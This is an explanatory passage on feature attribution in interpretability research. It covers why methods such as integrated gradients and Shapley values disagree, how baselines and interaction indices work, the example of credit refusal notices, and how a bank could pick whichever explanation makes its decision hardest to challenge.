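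Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between two methods that scored whole regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient, which scored individual pixels.

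On tabular data, gradients agreed with smoothed gradients, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient times input, but the two groups disagreed with each other. This may be because they measure different quantities. A gradient measures how fast the output changes with an input, while integrated gradients and gradient times input measure how much an input contributes relative to a baseline. For the function 10x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 100, the gradients are 10 and 1, but the contributions relative to a baseline of zero are 10 and 100. Gradients therefore rank x₁ higher and contributions rank x₂ higher, and each ranking is correct for the quantity it measures.

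*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds similar gaps between the questions researchers ask and the quantities that several families of interpretability methods estimate. The problem also occurs when researchers attribute a model's behavior to its training data. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show that influence scores can rank training examples differently even when every score is exact. The scores depend on which behavior researchers measure, how they change each example, and how they assume the model would be retrained.

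Before concluding that two methods really disagree, an analyst can follow a short protocol from *Local Additive Feature Attribution*:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and divide the input into the same units, such as words or tokens.
2. Compare their baselines and what each method means by an absent input.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it with more samples or steps.
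4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on the first two points and approximation error can't explain the difference.

The two DePass scores for "Catalonia" fail the first check because one treats it as two tokens and the other as one word. Integrated gradients from baselines of (0, 0) and (1, 1) fail the second check because the baselines differ. For a·b², integrated gradients and the Shapley value pass all the checks, so their disagreement is substantive.

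The same survey sorts the choices behind an attribution into five kinds: how to represent an absent input, which baseline to use, which path to follow, which nearby inputs to sample, and what quantity to conserve when passing credit backward. It also proposes a ten-item reporting checklist that includes the output, the baseline, random seeds and known ways the method can fail. For transformers, the checklist should also include a list of frozen terms, because CP-LRP and AttnLRP could otherwise look the same on most items while differing on whether attention weights receive credit.

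A separate user study by Krishna and colleagues shows the need for such a protocol. In 86% of responses about resolving disagreements, participants either described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or said they did not know what to do.

### Letting axioms decide

Some researchers think we should choose the one decomposition that satisfies the right axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients this way, and supporters of the Shapley value often cite its uniqueness theorem. Their best argument is that nobody has a list of correct attributions for a large network, so a strange explanation could mean that the method is wrong or that the model relies on something strange. A researcher can judge a requirement such as symmetry without knowing which is true, and can then prove that the method meets it for every network.

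A fixed rule is also useful when people have competing interests. Departments that share a telephone bill can agree in advance on how to divide the cost, even if they never agree on how much of it each one really caused.

As with a·b², the theorems single out a method only after someone has chosen the axioms, the baseline and the units that receive credit. Axioms are more convincing as reasons to reject a method than as reasons to choose one. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a particular input can use the dummy axiom to rule out methods that give credit to unused inputs.

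### Letting the question decide

Others hold that a decomposition is right only relative to a question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes this view, and Shanklin and colleagues defend a version of it for tests of faithfulness. They illustrate it with the notices that US lenders must send stating the principal reasons for refusing credit.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values. Their method divides the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors, and the notice names those with the largest shares. In their illustration, the reference profile had a favorable value, at the 75th percentile, for every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a profile close to the passing score would be better. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving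 it, and should help the applicant see where the application fell short. Official guidance also gives, as an example, a comparison with applicants at or just above the passing score. The purpose of the notice therefore helps determine the baseline, which the axioms do not specify.

The purpose of an explanation doesn't always determine which decomposition to prefer. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. A missed payment raises it by 3 and recent credit applications by 2.5. The Shapley value gives 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice listing the two largest contributions would include only the missed payment and the recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the figure for credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the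 lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues do not think this proves that notices should use leave-one-out scores. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so a notice based on leave-one-out scores would list neither. Dividing a joint effect between factors avoids counting it twice but can hide the most useful correction. A lender has to decide whether avoiding double counting or showing the most useful correction matters more for the notice.

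One objection to this position is that people can defend almost any attribution by finding a question it answers. Stating the question before calculating the attribution makes this harder and makes some answers testable.

### Reporting interactions instead of shares

A more radical position is that an effect can't be divided into shares among causes that interact. The best-known argument for it comes from genetics. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, reprinted from 1974, objected to dividing a trait into a part due to genes and a part due to environment. Lewontin argued that if two people both lay the bricks of a wall, we can count the bricks each one laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each one built.

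Statisticians can still divide the variation in a trait across a population into genetic and environmental parts. *Diversity and its causes* explains Lewontin's point that the size of each part depends on which genotypes and environments the sample contains. The same is true when a network multiplies a gate by a value. In a set of reviews where the gate is always 2, all the variation in the output comes from the value. In a set where the value is always 5, it all comes from the gate, even though the network does the same multiplication.

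In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober made a related distinction between how much a cause contributed and how much difference it made. Two forces acting on an object each contribute an acceleration, and the accelerations add up. When causes interact, we can still ask what difference each made, but the question of how much each contributed may have no answer.

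An interaction index measures the joint effect directly. For two inputs, it is the output with both present, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither:

I(a, b) = v({a, b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅)

With more than two inputs, researchers can average this quantity over the different sets of other inputs that might be present. The table applies the two-input formula to the two kinds of credit penalty, each worth 4 points.

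| | Penalty needs both factors | Either factor is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each factor alone | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Effect of both together | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 |
| Interaction | 4 | −4 |

The Shapley values are the same for both penalties, although an applicant could avoid the first by correcting one factor but would have to correct two to avoid the second. The separate effects and the interaction together show this difference.

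Interactions can also make an explanation more natural. Suppose the gate in the film-review example would be 1 without "very". With that baseline for the gate and zero for the value, "good" adds 5 alone, "very" adds nothing alone, and their combination adds another 5. This is a better description of how the words work than a split of 10 and 0 or 5 and 5. Kamath and colleagues similarly assign part of an attention score to a pair of query and key features without dividing it between them.

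But interaction scores also depend on choices. If both baselines in the film-review example are zero, the separate effects disappear and the interaction becomes 10. Different indices can also disagree. For a·b² at a = 3 and b = 2, with a zero baseline, the formula above assigns all 12 to the interaction. Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients again to each input's score, assigns 1.33 to a alone, 5.33 to b alone and 5.33 to the two together. These scores also add up to 12, so this decomposition is exact too. The method gives b some credit alone because b appears twice in the product, even though b has no effect when a is zero.

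The number of interactions is another problem. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so nobody could read the full result. The number of passes through the network needed to calculate Integrated Hessians also grows with the square of the number of steps along the path. Researchers would have to select or group the interactions, which again affects what the explanation shows.

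The argument against assigning each cause a share of the output is therefore strong when causes multiply, but it doesn't apply when they add. A transformer combines causes in both ways. The residual stream is a sum, so it makes sense to ask how much each component added to it. Shares are harder to defend where a gate, an attention weight or a normalization divisor changes the effect of those contributions.

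### When the person explaining has something to gain

These choices matter more when the person making them has an interest in the answer. Suppose a bank's model multiplies an applicant's income score of 50 by a factor of 0.6 that depends on where the applicant lives, giving 30. If the bank treats the factor as a constant, income gets all 30 points and the address gets none. The attributions add up exactly, and the bank can truthfully report that the address received no credit, even though the applicant would have scored 50 with a factor of 1.

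Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this freedom to choose a method makes such explanations unsuitable for settling disputes. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a team fixing its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a customer challenging a bank. A team can try several methods and keep whichever helps, but a bank that does the same has a reason to keep whichever makes its decision hardest to challenge.

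The bank can influence an explanation without falsifying anything. Bordt and colleagues list four choices that affect the result: the method, its settings, the reference data and the exact shape of the model. They applied four methods to one person's predicted income and got clearly different explanations. They also trained a linear model and a random forest on diabetes data. The two models' predictions matched 94% of the time, but their SHAP explanations could still differ for a patient who received the same prediction from both. A company could therefore choose between equally accurate models partly because of how their explanations look.

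Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on real breast cancer data, where it reached 96% accuracy, and another on the same data with random labels. The two classifiers' SHAP explanations were hard to distinguish, so a reader relying on the explanation alone could not easily tell whether the model had learned anything about the disease.

Regulators could reduce this freedom by fixing the method, the baseline and the frozen terms before anyone sees a result. The company would still have some freedom, because it designs and trains the model. A fixed rule might also be wrong for some cases, as the credit notices show. Bordt and colleagues think outside examiners would usually do better to test the model's decisions directly. In the bank example, an examiner who can run the model needs only to change the address and compare the two scores.
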